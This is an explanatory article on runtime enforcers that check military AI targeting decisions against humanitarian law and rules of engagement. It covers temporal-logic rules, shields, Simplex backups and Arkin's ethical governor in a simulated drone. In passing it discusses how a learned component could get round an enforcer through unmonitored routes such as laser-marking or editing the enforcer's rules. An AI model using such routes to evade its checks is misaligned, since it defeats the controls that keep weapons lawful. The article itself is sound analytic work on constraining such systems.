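# Enforcing humanitarian law at runtime in military AI: what formal rules can and cannot check

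## What would be enforced, and on what kind of system?

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Runtime enforcement is a computer science technique in which a separate program checks each action a system is about to take against written rules and blocks any that break them. Researchers have proposed combining the two by placing an enforcer, a component with explicit rules, between military software that learns from data and the weapons or decisions that the software drives. The enforcer would block any proposed attack that the law forbids. Whether this can work depends on what the software can supply and what the law requires.

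### From sensor to action

A learned decision system is one whose perception, planning or recommendations come from a model trained on data rather than from written rules. The simplest version works in four stages. A sensor measures light, heat, sound or radar returns. A classifier, usually a neural network, turns the measurements into a label with a score, such as "truck, 0.91". A planner combines the labels with positions and the mission, then outputs a next step, such as continuing to watch, moving closer or firing a particular munition at a particular point. The last stage is the action, which may be a command to a launcher or a line of text on an officer's screen.

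Some systems combine the classifier and the planner. If a language model reads intelligence reports and drafts a plan of attack in one pass, an enforcer has no label to inspect unless the designers make the model output one.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support tools differ at the last link. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an ICRC position paper, explains that a person activates the weapon, and sensor readings then trigger the strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. A decision-support tool may find the target, rank it and suggest a weapon, but a human decides whether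 to attack.

Autonomy and learning are separate properties. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon with no learned model, and the ICRC notes that air-defence systems, which can be autonomous, generally run on simple rule-based software. A decision-support tool may consist entirely of learned models and never fire anything. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same type of software can serve in both autonomous weapons and decision-support tools. Stop Killer Robots reports in its *Frequently asked questions* that militaries already use decision-support and target-recommendation systems in Gaza and Ukraine. Autonomous weapons in service have so far been used more narrowly. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human operator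 who can step in. The ICRC also says this practice is loosening as armed forces bring AI into targeting and broaden the types of target.

In a decision-support tool, an enforcer can withhold or flag a recommendation, and a person still decides whether to strike. In an autonomous weapon, it may be the last check. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, identifies the core problem with such weapons: the environment triggers them, so the user neither knows nor chooses the specific target, time or place. The ICRC concludes, while acknowledging that views diverge, that the attack legally begins when the user activates the weapon, and that the user must judge at that moment every strike that might follow. If the ICRC is right, an enforcer operates after the user's legal assessment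 and before the strike, and can at best hold the weapon to the assumptions on which the user relied.

### Training, verifying, checking

Take a plain rule: never fire outside the authorised area. Engineers have three ways to apply it to a learned system.

Developers can train the model to follow a rule by penalising outputs that break it, or by supplying many examples of outputs that respect it, until violations become rare. This adds no computation when the model is used, and it works even for standards that nobody can define precisely, because examples take the place of a definition. But training produces only a tendency to comply. Nobody can locate the rule in the trained network, and the model may behave differently on inputs unlike its training data. In war, adversaries create such inputs deliberately. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons why autonomous weapons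 are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than similar technology in peacetime.

Engineers can verify the model before use. Strictly, this means proving mathematically that the output respects the rule for every input in a stated set. The area rule is a fair candidate for such a proof when the model is a planner whose inputs are coordinates. But a proof needs a formula for the property, and for a network that reads images, no one has a formula over pixel values that means "this is a civilian". Engineers then fall back on testing, which supports a statistical claim about conditions that resemble the test. Both proofs and test results apply only to the version of the model that was checked.

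Or they can leave the model as it is and check each action as the system proposes it. The enforcer needs a description of the proposed action, the facts that the rule mentions, and control over the last link of the chain. It does not need to know why the planner made the proposal. (How it blocks an action, and what it does instead, is a matter of mechanism that the next section takes up.)

Runtime checking appeals most where the other two methods are weakest. An armed force can check an opaque model's outputs even when it cannot explain them. If the model comes from a vendor, the armed force may have neither its parameters nor its training data, so it cannot retrain the model and may be unable to prove anything about it. The vendor can also ship an update that changes the model's behaviour, which leaves the armed force with test results for a version it no longer runs. The ICRC holds that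 a state must carry out a new legal review whenever a change in functioning affects how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets, which is a heavy demand if updates are frequent. A rule set that the armed force owns can stay the same when the model changes, and a legal adviser can read it.

A rule works as intended after a software update only if its inputs keep their meaning. Suppose the vendor's updated system starts to label pickup trucks with mounted guns, and occasionally pickup trucks with ladders, as "military vehicle". The rule would then permit different strikes even though its text had not changed.

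The other problem is legal. The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature if the user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using one to "blind firing". An enforcer narrows the range of things the weapon can do, but it does not make the model inside it easier to explain or indicate which of those things the weapon will do. If the system is confined to a patch of open sea and a few warship signatures, the range may be so narrow that the user can predict the effects well enough, but that is hard to believe of a system used in a town.

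### The rules in plain words

The main written source is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers international armed conflicts. Its targeting rules mostly concern "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Three groups of rules matter here.

**Distinction.** Under Article 48, the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians, who keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as those not directed at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to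 military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50) and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use (Article 52).

**Proportionality.** Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack on a lawful target if it may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are judged by what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills nobody may still have been unlawful.

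**Precautions.** Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. Anyone carrying out an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Attackers must give effective advance warning where the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations.

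Additional Protocol I has 175 parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it; India, Israel and Turkey did not sign. The rules still bind these states through customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC cites its own study of custom for each of the three groups of rules: Rules 1 and 7 for distinction, Rule 14 for proportionality, and Rules 15 to 21 for precautions. Article 1(2) of the Protocol also confirms that established custom still protects civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers.

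Customary and treaty law differ on how to treat a person whose status is in doubt, and this affects how an enforcer is programmed. The ICRC's paper describes the response to doubt as an assessment of whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack, and attributes the presumption of civilian status specifically to the Protocol. An enforcer must do something definite when the facts are uncertain. For a party to the Protocol, the default is to treat the person as a civilian. A state outside it might argue for a looser default, so two allies flying the same drone could load different settings.

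### Orders that are stricter than the law

Armed forces usually give troops rules of engagement (ROE) rather than the treaty text. ROE are orders on when and how troops may use force, and they combine law with policy and tactics. For example, the law might permit a strike on an army truck next to an empty school, but a government worried about public opinion or an ally's consent might order its pilots not to fire within 500 metres of any school, or to ask a higher headquarters first. Commanders can change these orders from one mission to the next. ROE may be stricter than the law, but they cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

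ROE are easier for a machine to check than the law is, because they can be written as distances, times, lists and approvals. The limits that specialists propose for autonomous weapons take much the same form. Boulanin and colleagues group control measures into limits on the weapon's use (type of target, area, duration), control of the environment (keeping civilians out) and human supervision. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature and to cap the area, the duration and the number of engagements. An enforcer could count or measure several of these. But the limits are meant to make a human's legal assessment possible, and a strike that satisfies every numerical limit can still be disproportionate.

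### One strike, followed through the chain

Suppose an armed drone is flying over a road outside a village, in a war between two parties to the Protocol. Its camera records a vehicle and, 60 metres away, warm shapes beside a building. The classifier outputs "troop truck, 0.91" for the vehicle and "person" four times for the shapes. The planner proposes to fire one guided munition at the truck now. Its command goes to the enforcer before it can reach the launcher.

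| Rule | Facts the check would need | Judgements the check would need |
|---|---|---|
| ROE | Is the truck inside the authorised area? Has the order expired? Is the munition on the approved list? How far is the nearest school? | Few, unless the order contains a term such as "hostile intent" |
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51, 52) | What kind of vehicle is it? Who is aboard, and what is it carrying at this moment? | Does it make an effective contribution to military action? Does its destruction offer a definite advantage now? Is there doubt? |
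| Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) | Are the four people civilians? What would the blast and fragments reach? | How much is the loss of this truck worth to the attacker? Is the expected harm excessive beside it? |
| Precautions (Article 57) | Which other sensors, weapons and moments are available? Has anyone given a warning? | Was the verification enough? Which alternatives are feasible? |

The ROE checks use a position, a clock and a list, but most of the facts needed to check distinction have to come from the classifier, the component the enforcer is meant to contain. Even a correct label may not settle whether the target is a military objective. If the army requisitioned the truck from a farmer to carry soldiers, it is a military objective only while that use lasts, as the ICRC notes of such a vehicle, and its outline is the same before and after. A correct "tank" label would come close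 to answering the legal question, because a tank is military by nature. How much judgement distinction requires therefore depends heavily on which targets the weapon is allowed to attack.

Proportionality depends partly on the target's military value, which no sensor on the drone can measure. A truck's value depends on the commander's plan and the wider battle, so identical trucks may have very different values on different days.

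Several of the precautionary duties in Article 57 require comparing a proposed strike with alternatives, such as another weapon, another target or a later time. An enforcer that receives one proposal at a time cannot detect that the truck will have left the village in four minutes, so the designers would have to supply it with the alternatives as well. The duty to cancel an attack also continues after the decision to fire. If a bus turns onto the road while the operator could still divert the munition, a check that the strike passed ten seconds earlier is out of date.

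The ICRC's position is that people must fill the right-hand column. It holds that humans determine whether an attack is lawful, that a weapon's technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precautions, and that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own. An encoded rule is one such instruction. Designers have a few options. They can have the enforcer stop and ask a person, which requires time and a working radio link. They can replace the judgement with a number, such as a maximum count of people within 100 metres, and accept that the number is not the legal test. Or a commander can make the judgement in advance and enter it as a fact, such as "trucks on this road are military objectives until 16:00". The enforcer can easily check that, but at 15:50 it will still be relying on what the commander knew in the morning, and it will apply the rule to whatever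 the classifier labels a truck.

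## How does a runtime enforcer stop a prohibited action?

Computer scientists developed most of the theory of runtime enforcement for ordinary software, such as operating systems and databases. Lawyers usually use "enforcement" to mean the steps officials take against a violation, while computer scientists use it to mean preventing one. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) draw this distinction in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, a project to turn European privacy law into rules a machine can apply.

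### From event to verdict

Suppose the drone's planner proposes to fire at the truck. The enforcer then works through four steps.

1. It records the proposal as an event with a name, some arguments and a time, such as "release, munition 2, at this grid position, 14:04". The log already holds earlier events, including orders from headquarters.
2. It computes the predicates, the yes-or-no statements that the rules mention. A geometry routine works out whether the target is inside the authorised area. Other predicates come from the classifier. Some designs also try the action on a copy of the world model to predict its effects, as a later section describes.
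3. It evaluates the formula, which combines the predicates into a single true or false.
4. It allows the action, blocks it, or puts another in its place.

The last step works only if the launcher accepts only commands that have passed through the enforcer. Similarly, Hublet and colleagues note that engineers can make it possible to block the use of personal data by building software that always requests permission first. After a refusal, the planner can keep running and propose another action.

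How much an enforcer can do depends on the action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) sorts actions into four kinds, which on an armed drone might look like this:

| Kind of action | What the enforcer can do | Example on an armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Block it or add it | A change of course |
| Insertable | Add it, but not block it | An alert to the operator |
| Suppressible | Block it, but not add it | A weapon release |
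| Observable | Only record it | A person walking into the road |

Weapon release belongs in the third row by choice. An enforcer that could order a release would itself be making attacks.

### A ten-minute authorisation

Many rules of engagement depend on what happened earlier. For example, a rule might prohibit weapon release unless a commander authorised it in the last ten minutes and has not revoked the authorisation since.

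Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its past-time version includes "once" (at some point up to now), "historically" (at every point up to now) and "since". It suits an enforcer because the truth of a past-time formula depends only on the log so far. The rule becomes

$$\text{release} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{revoke}\;\; \mathsf{S}_{[0,10]}\;\; \text{authorise})$$

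and the enforcer checks it at every event. The arrow means "only if", and S is the timed "since". *TEMPORA* (2025), a paper on verifying timed properties, explains the operator: the right-hand statement was true at some past point, the left-hand statement has been true from then until now, and the time elapsed lies within the interval. Here that means an authorisation at most ten minutes old, with no revocation after it. Hublet and colleagues use a similar formula for privacy, in which any use of personal data requires earlier consent.

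Six events are enough to show the rule at work.

| Time | Event | Age of latest authorisation | Revoked since? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Commander authorises | 0 min | No | Rule satisfied, nothing to block |
| 14:04 | Planner proposes release | 4 min | No | Allow |
| 14:07 | Commander revokes | 7 min | Yes | Rule satisfied, nothing to block |
| 14:08 | Planner proposes release | 8 min | Yes | Block |
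| 14:10 | Commander authorises again | 0 min | No | Rule satisfied, nothing to block |
| 14:21 | Planner proposes release | 11 min | No | Block |

In the three rows without a release, the formula is true because its condition is false. At 14:08 the authorisation is recent enough, but the commander has withdrawn it. At 14:21 nobody has withdrawn the new authorisation, but it expired a minute earlier.

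The enforcer can check the rule at each step without rereading the log. Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, describe the standard construction, which gives each part of the formula a small unit of memory and updates it at every step from the new inputs and the previous values. This rule has six parts: the three events, "not revoke", the "since" clause and the whole conditional. Each part except the "since" clause needs only one true-or-false value. With an upper time limit like this one, the "since" clause needs only a flag and a clock that restarts at each authorisation, because the latest authorisation has the most time left and the fewest later events that could cancel it.

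An armed force would load many such rules, and several might contain the same clause about authorisation. Demir and Ulus merge shared parts so that the monitor computes each once, and in their tests it ran 6 to 12 times as fast as a tool that runs every rule separately. Hublet and colleagues cite a study that checked millions of log entries against policies with more than 1,000 operators, though they knew of no study on that scale with legal provisions. Computing power is unlikely to limit an enforcer of humanitarian law.

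Writing the rule as a formula settles, sometimes by accident, questions that the English left open. One authorisation applies to any number of releases for ten minutes, which the commander may not have intended. If an authorisation and a revocation have the same timestamp, the release goes through, because "since" covers only revocations after the authorisation. A cautious designer would want to block the release, and can do so by also requiring that no revocation has the same timestamp as the authorisation.

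Lost messages matter too. If the enemy jams the radio at 14:01, a revocation sent at 14:02 never becomes an event, and the drone may fire until 14:10. The expiry still works, because it needs only the enforcer's own clock. (Facts that arrive but are wrong are a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

### What an enforcer can achieve by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a program can enforce if it can only watch another program and stop it. He described such enforcers as security automata, which have a set of states. Each state lists the steps it accepts and the state that follows each one. The enforcer checks every step against the current state before the watched program takes it. If the state accepts the step, the program continues. Otherwise, the enforcer terminates the program. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages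 after reading a file. The automaton starts in a state that accepts every step, and reading a file moves it to a second state that accepts every step except sending.

An enforcer of this kind has no information about a program's future steps. It cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop before that step. It must also reject a bad run after a finite time. Schneider proved that any rule it can enforce is therefore a safety property, meaning that a run that breaks the rule does so at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo the violation.

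The rule "never attack a hospital" fits this description because a violation happens at a definite moment, no later action can undo it, and the enforcer can block the command before it reaches the launcher. The automaton needs only one state, which accepts every action except an attack on a hospital. It relies on the predicates to determine whether a building is a hospital and whether it still has legal protection.

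The law of armed conflict also obliges the parties to search for and collect the wounded. If that duty has no fixed deadline, no finite record can violate it, since a search could still begin later. Computer scientists call this a liveness property, which *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) informally defines as the requirement that something good eventually happens. The enforcer never has a point at which it should halt the system, and halting it would only ensure that it collects nobody. The paper also warns that engineers use "safety specification" more loosely, to include deadlines and eventual goals. A document headed "safety requirements" may therefore contain rules that an enforcer cannot impose by halting the system.

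Adding a deadline to a duty does not let an enforcer enforce the duty by halting the system. "Search within an hour" is a safety property, because the violation is detectable as soon as the hour is up, but the enforcer cannot stop the clock, as Schneider noted of a similar rule. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this into an exact condition by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. In one of its examples, a rule bans logins for three time units after a failure, and the enforcer can impose it by refusing logins until that time has passed. Another rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. No enforcer can impose that rule by halting, because the event that completes the violation is a tick of the clock.

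In war too, halting works only if every violation happens at an action that the enforcer can prevent. An enforcer can impose "no second strike on the same place within 30 minutes", because only a strike can break that rule. It cannot impose "search within an hour of the strike", because that rule is broken when the hour passes without a search.

Schneider's results are useful for rules of engagement. Several enforcers run in sequence impose all their rules together, so a force can add a mission's orders to a fixed set of legal rules. An enforcer for a stricter rule also enforces the looser one. But a rule that forbids every action satisfies every prohibition, and a weapon that never fires is useless, so evaluators must also consider which actions an enforcer allows.

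All this assumes that the enforcer monitors every route to the forbidden result. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deeply buried, and that the predicate "send" must cover them all. The same is true of the predicate "attack". A drone that cannot fire may still be able to mark the truck with a laser to guide another aircraft's bomb, or send the truck's coordinates to artillery, and a predicate that covers only launcher commands would miss both. The learned component must also be unable to change the enforcer's rules or memory.

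### Inserting and suppressing

Terminating a whole program is a crude response for an aircraft in flight. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied enforcers that can change the program's stream of actions instead. A suppression automaton can drop a single action and let the program continue, an insertion automaton can add actions that the program did not take, and an edit automaton can do both. They require any enforcer to be sound and transparent. An enforcer is sound if its output always obeys the rule. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the rule, so an enforcer that satisfies the rule by never letting a weapon fire would not qualify.

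Insertion seems to be the way to enforce positive duties. In one example, a passenger on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket either before or after boarding. If someone boards without having shown one, the automaton inserts the action "show ticket to driver". If the passenger then shows the ticket anyway, the duplicate does no harm.

Ligatti and colleagues also proved that if an enforcer must output every valid run unchanged, action by action, and the program may do anything in any order, then the enforcer can enforce only safety properties, even if it can edit the program's actions. It can enforce more when some different sequences are treated as equivalent, or when it is known beforehand that the program cannot produce certain sequences. On a drone, two identical warning broadcasts might count as equivalent to one, but firing two missiles is not equivalent to firing one.

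An enforcer is also limited to inserting actions that the machine can perform. After a strike, it could insert a message giving the positions of people who appear to be hurt, or a command to send a search drone. It cannot provide medics, and sending a message does not ensure that anyone collects the wounded. A force could reasonably encode the reporting and leave the rest of the duty to people.

### Shields for learned planners

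An enforcer that checks one action at a time may reach a point where no available action can prevent a violation. Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its authorised area needs 60 metres to turn. At 50 metres from the edge, it has broken no rule, but it can no longer avoid crossing.

A shield looks ahead to avoid such positions. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes shields as enforcers that replace actions and are built automatically from safety properties. Alshiekh and others applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trial and reward. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes a comparable gate for changes to cloud systems, notes that these shields enforce temporal-logic constraints by monitoring or correcting unsafe actions.

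To build a shield, designers need a model that lists, for each situation, what the system can do and everything the environment might do in response. An algorithm treats this model as a game between the system and the environment. It marks every situation that breaks the rule, then every situation from which the environment could force the system into a marked one, and repeats until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in unmarked situations whatever the environment does, and every unmarked situation has at least one such action.

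Designers can place the shield before or after the planner's choice. A shield placed before the choice removes the forbidden actions, and the planner selects from the rest. This suits a planner that scores a fixed menu of moves, but is awkward for a language model that writes its plan as free text. A shield placed after the choice inspects it and substitutes a permitted action if necessary. This works with a vendor's product whose internals are inaccessible, but the substitute may fit badly with the rest of the plan. In both positions, the planner can still choose any permitted action, so the shield does not make a poor planner choose better.

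The guarantee covers only what the model contains. The model can be much simpler than the world, with positions on a coarse grid and speeds in bands, as long as it includes everything the environment might do. Engineers can build such a model for the edge of an area or the level of a fuel tank. For the road outside the village, the model would have to allow for people leaving the building, a bus coming round the corner and an enemy who has studied how the shield behaves. The shield may permit no shot at all if the designers allow for all of this, and it will permit shots that hit the bus if they leave the bus out.

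### A verified backup in aviation

Aviation's version of this idea is called runtime assurance. It builds on the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising groups of AI agents in engineering work, traces to 2001. An unverified, high-performance controller flies the aircraft. A decision module monitors the aircraft's state and switches to a simpler, verified controller when the aircraft nears the boundary of its safe envelope, the range of conditions from which it can still recover. *GURU* lists applications in flight control and, more recently, in spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for vehicles and drones that contain large general-purpose models.

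The backup should work by a different method from the learned controller, rather than being a second copy of it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that simple redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components because an input that causes one network to fail is likely to cause its copy to fail too.

Engineers also have to set the boundary so that the backup takes over early enough to recover the aircraft but does not keep taking over needlessly. *Synergistic Simplex* mentions Neural Simplex, which tries to reduce such needless takeovers by having the safe controller pass limited information to the learned one.

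For flight, a plausible backup is a gentle turn back towards the middle of the authorised area, which is simple enough to verify because the physics is well understood. For weapon release, the obvious backup is to hold fire, which is even easier to verify. The ethical governor, described in the next section, works roughly this way when it checks a simulated drone's weapon. But Simplex does not help with the attack itself. To take over from a learned targeting system and still strike, the backup would need a simple, verified method of choosing lawful targets, and with such a method the learned system would hardly be needed.

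### A monitor on a real helicopter's data

The German Aerospace Center has tried a monitor of this type on data from a working aircraft. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues built it for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter, and describe it in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020). They wrote the rules in RTLola, a language for calculations over streams of sensor readings, and compiled them onto a configurable chip. The monitor doesn't share a processor or memory with the flight software, which gives it much of the isolation that Schneider requires.

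One set of rules covered a twelve-sided geofence. At each reading, the monitor drew a line from the last position to the current one and checked whether the line crossed any side. Another set tested whether the GPS readings were plausible, for instance by warning when the receiver too often detected fewer than nine satellites. A third compared the GPS readings with the accelerometer's.

Baumeister and colleagues had scheduled a flight test, but their published results come from replaying logs of past missions at their original speed on a machine identical to the one aboard. The monitor detected all twelve crossings of the fence in a reconnaissance mission. They also replayed a recording made while people pushed the aircraft around an enclosed yard, where reflected signals caused errors of up to 1.5 metres per second in the GPS speed. In that replay, the monitor reported 113 violations of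 the GPS checks, many with the same cause, and raised 36 alarms for disagreement between the sensors. Running any of the three rule sets took no more than about 2.1 watts.

The replay is good evidence that a small chip can check real rules on real sensor data without disturbing the aircraft. It is not evidence about enforcement, because the monitor could not influence the helicopter. The fence rule also raises its alarm only after the aircraft has crossed. That may be acceptable for a helicopter that can turn round, but a weapon check has to come before the release. The yard recording also raises the question of whether a sensor alarm, which means that the enforcer can no longer rely on its inputs, should block every release until it clears. Someone has to decide this beforehand.

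### When holding fire has a cost

Blocking a command is the cautious choice only where the system can safely wait. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters mostly concern the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions. Its own filter also checks whether the mission can still be completed after a command, with checkpoints within reach, restricted regions avoidable and enough of the budget left. A military version could refuse a detour that would leave a drone without the fuel to get home. It would still judge the harm from blocking by the effect on the mission, whereas in air defence people can die because a command was blocked.

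A missile that appears on radar 9 kilometres from a ship and approaches at 300 metres per second will hit in 30 seconds. If the interceptor must launch at least 10 seconds before impact, the enforcer has 20 seconds, and blocking the launch for 21 seconds in effect lets the missile hit. Firing is not safe either, since debris may fall on a coastal town or the radar contact may be an airliner. Because neither option is known to be safe, the Simplex design has no verified backup to switch to. The enforcer also cannot guarantee that the ship intercepts in time, because that duty has the same form as Basin and colleagues' delivery rule.

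The most attractive option is to replace the shot rather than block it. A shield could look for a permitted alternative, such as an intercept point further out to sea or decoys in place of an interceptor, if the designers included them in its model. The system can also refer the choice to an operator. This may work with 20 seconds available, but the designers still need a default in case nobody answers.

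They could also allow some rules to be overridden. A commander may waive a rule of engagement about keeping clear of an air corridor, but not the ban on attacking civilians. An enforcer that stores both as formulas of equal rank cannot determine which may be waived, so the rules need an order of priority. The section on exceptions and conflicts covers how logicians write such an order.

If the enforcer finds no alternative action and no operator responds, it applies a preset default. The default can vary by location. It might be to fire for a warship far from any air route, and to hold fire for a battery beside a busy airport. In cases between these, whoever sets the default has to weigh the lives of the crew against the lives of people below the intercept, before knowing where the debris will fall.

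## How did the ethical governor apply the laws of war to a simulated drone?

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his students Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a system to enforce the laws of war and tested it on a simulated armed drone. They called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that researchers generally credit it as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

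The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant. Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the project was hard to sell and that the grant was far smaller than his earlier defence grants. He also said he got "little or no feedback" after handing in such projects.

### Rules as records

The governor sits between the software that controls the drone's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its commands. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe it as a bolt-on component that forces a second opinion before any lethal action. Each rule is a data record. The one that matters most in the first demonstration holds this information, put here in plain words:

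| What the record holds | Entry for this rule |
|---|---|
| Kind of rule | Prohibition |
| Where the rule comes from | The laws of war |
| Short name | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Explanation for the operator | Nobody may attack cultural property, such as a building used for worship, art or science |
| Switched on for this mission? | Yes |
| Formula the program tests | Target discriminated AND target near a cultural landmark |

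"Discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. The governor evaluates only the formula. The name and explanation let the governor show an operator why it blocked or allowed an attack, but the program doesn't check that they match the formula.

The records are in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and the design requires permission from two people to alter them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.

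The design allowed for deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The prototype used plain propositional logic, with "and", "or" and "not", and a label on each rule's record marked the rule as a prohibition or an obligation. Arkin defended simple logic in an interview with the robotics website Robohub, arguing that the rules are explicit in many cases.

### Prohibitions first, then an obligation to fire

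Whenever the drone's control software proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor data, map data and mission parameters into logical assertions, such as "target within kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "target near a medical facility". It puts them in a shared store and recomputes them on every cycle. The interpreter then matches the assertions against the active rules.

The algorithm runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. It takes all three as given. If the target's identity is certain enough, it checks the prohibitions, and a single one that applies is enough to stop the attack. If none applies, it checks the obligations, and at least one must hold. With *F* for the condition of each active prohibition and *O* for the condition of each active obligation, the rule is

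$$\text{fire} \rightarrow \neg(F_1 \lor \dots \lor F_m) \land (O_1 \lor \dots \lor O_n)$$

When the check fails, the governor replaces the attack with a non-lethal action, which in the prototype means the drone carries on with its mission. It also reports which rule caused the failure, so that the planner or a human commander can try something else. If an enemy has surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies the person as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

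The second half of the formula makes the governor stricter than humanitarian law, which never obliges anyone to attack. The governor blocks even a lawful and useful strike if no order requires it. How much this restrains the drone depends on how broadly the obligations are written. The second demonstration relied on "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which covers every enemy convoy the drone might meet. Rules of engagement often say that troops *may* use force, but the prototype has no record type for a permission, so its programmers would have to turn "may" into "must" for such a strike to pass the check.

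Missing information affects obligations and prohibitions in opposite ways. The natural reading of the design is that the interpreter treats an assertion as false if nobody has posted it. The drone therefore holds fire if it fails to recognise a convoy, because the obligation does not apply, but it goes ahead with an attack if a hospital is missing from the map, because the prohibition does not apply.

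### Choosing the weapon and the release point

An attack that passes both checks goes on to a proportionality step. Arkin and colleagues based it on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, under which attackers must actively try to reduce civilian harm as well as not intend it. The step works as follows:

1. Take the most effective weapon available against the target.
2. Go through every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target, and discard those that would violate a prohibition.
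3. For each remaining position, estimate the "carnage", meaning structural damage and casualties, and keep the position with the lowest figure.
4. Look up whether that much harm is acceptable for a target of this importance. If it is, return the weapon and position.
5. If it isn't, or if no position survived, repeat the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapons are left, suppress the attack.

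The lookup table pairs five levels of military necessity (here, the target's priority) with four levels of collateral damage: none, low, medium and high. Each level of necessity has a maximum level of collateral damage, and the governor forbids any strike that would exceed it.

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
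| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin and colleagues call the values purely hypothetical, so it is fairer to criticize the table's form than its particular entries. Whoever fills in the table decides what counts as excessive before the drone takes off, and the program only looks up the answer. (A later section examines whether anyone could derive such values from the legal test.) Level 5, the top target priority, permits "high" damage. That category has no upper limit, so the table allows any amount of damage for these targets, an exception the law does not make.

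The algorithm minimises harm across release positions for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that passes the table, without checking whether a smaller weapon would do less harm. A shot that scores "low" can therefore pass even when a feasible alternative would have harmed nobody, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of precautions in Article 57.

### A funeral in the kill zone

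Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. They set the drone's control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In the first of the two published scenarios, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the control software orders an attack. The governor generates assertions including "target within kill zone", "target is discriminated", "target in proximity of a cultural landmark" and "target is a muster" (a gathering of soldiers). The programmers classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the attack meets the condition of the cultural-property proximity prohibition. The governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason, without going on to check the obligations or the table.

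US forces had faced a very similar choice in Afghanistan in July 2006. CBS News reported in *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* that they considered bombing a large group of Taliban, but held fire after deciding that the men were probably holding a funeral in a cemetery. The military did not explain the decision, but NBC News, which had published a drone photograph of the group, attributed it to rules of engagement that barred attacks on cemeteries.

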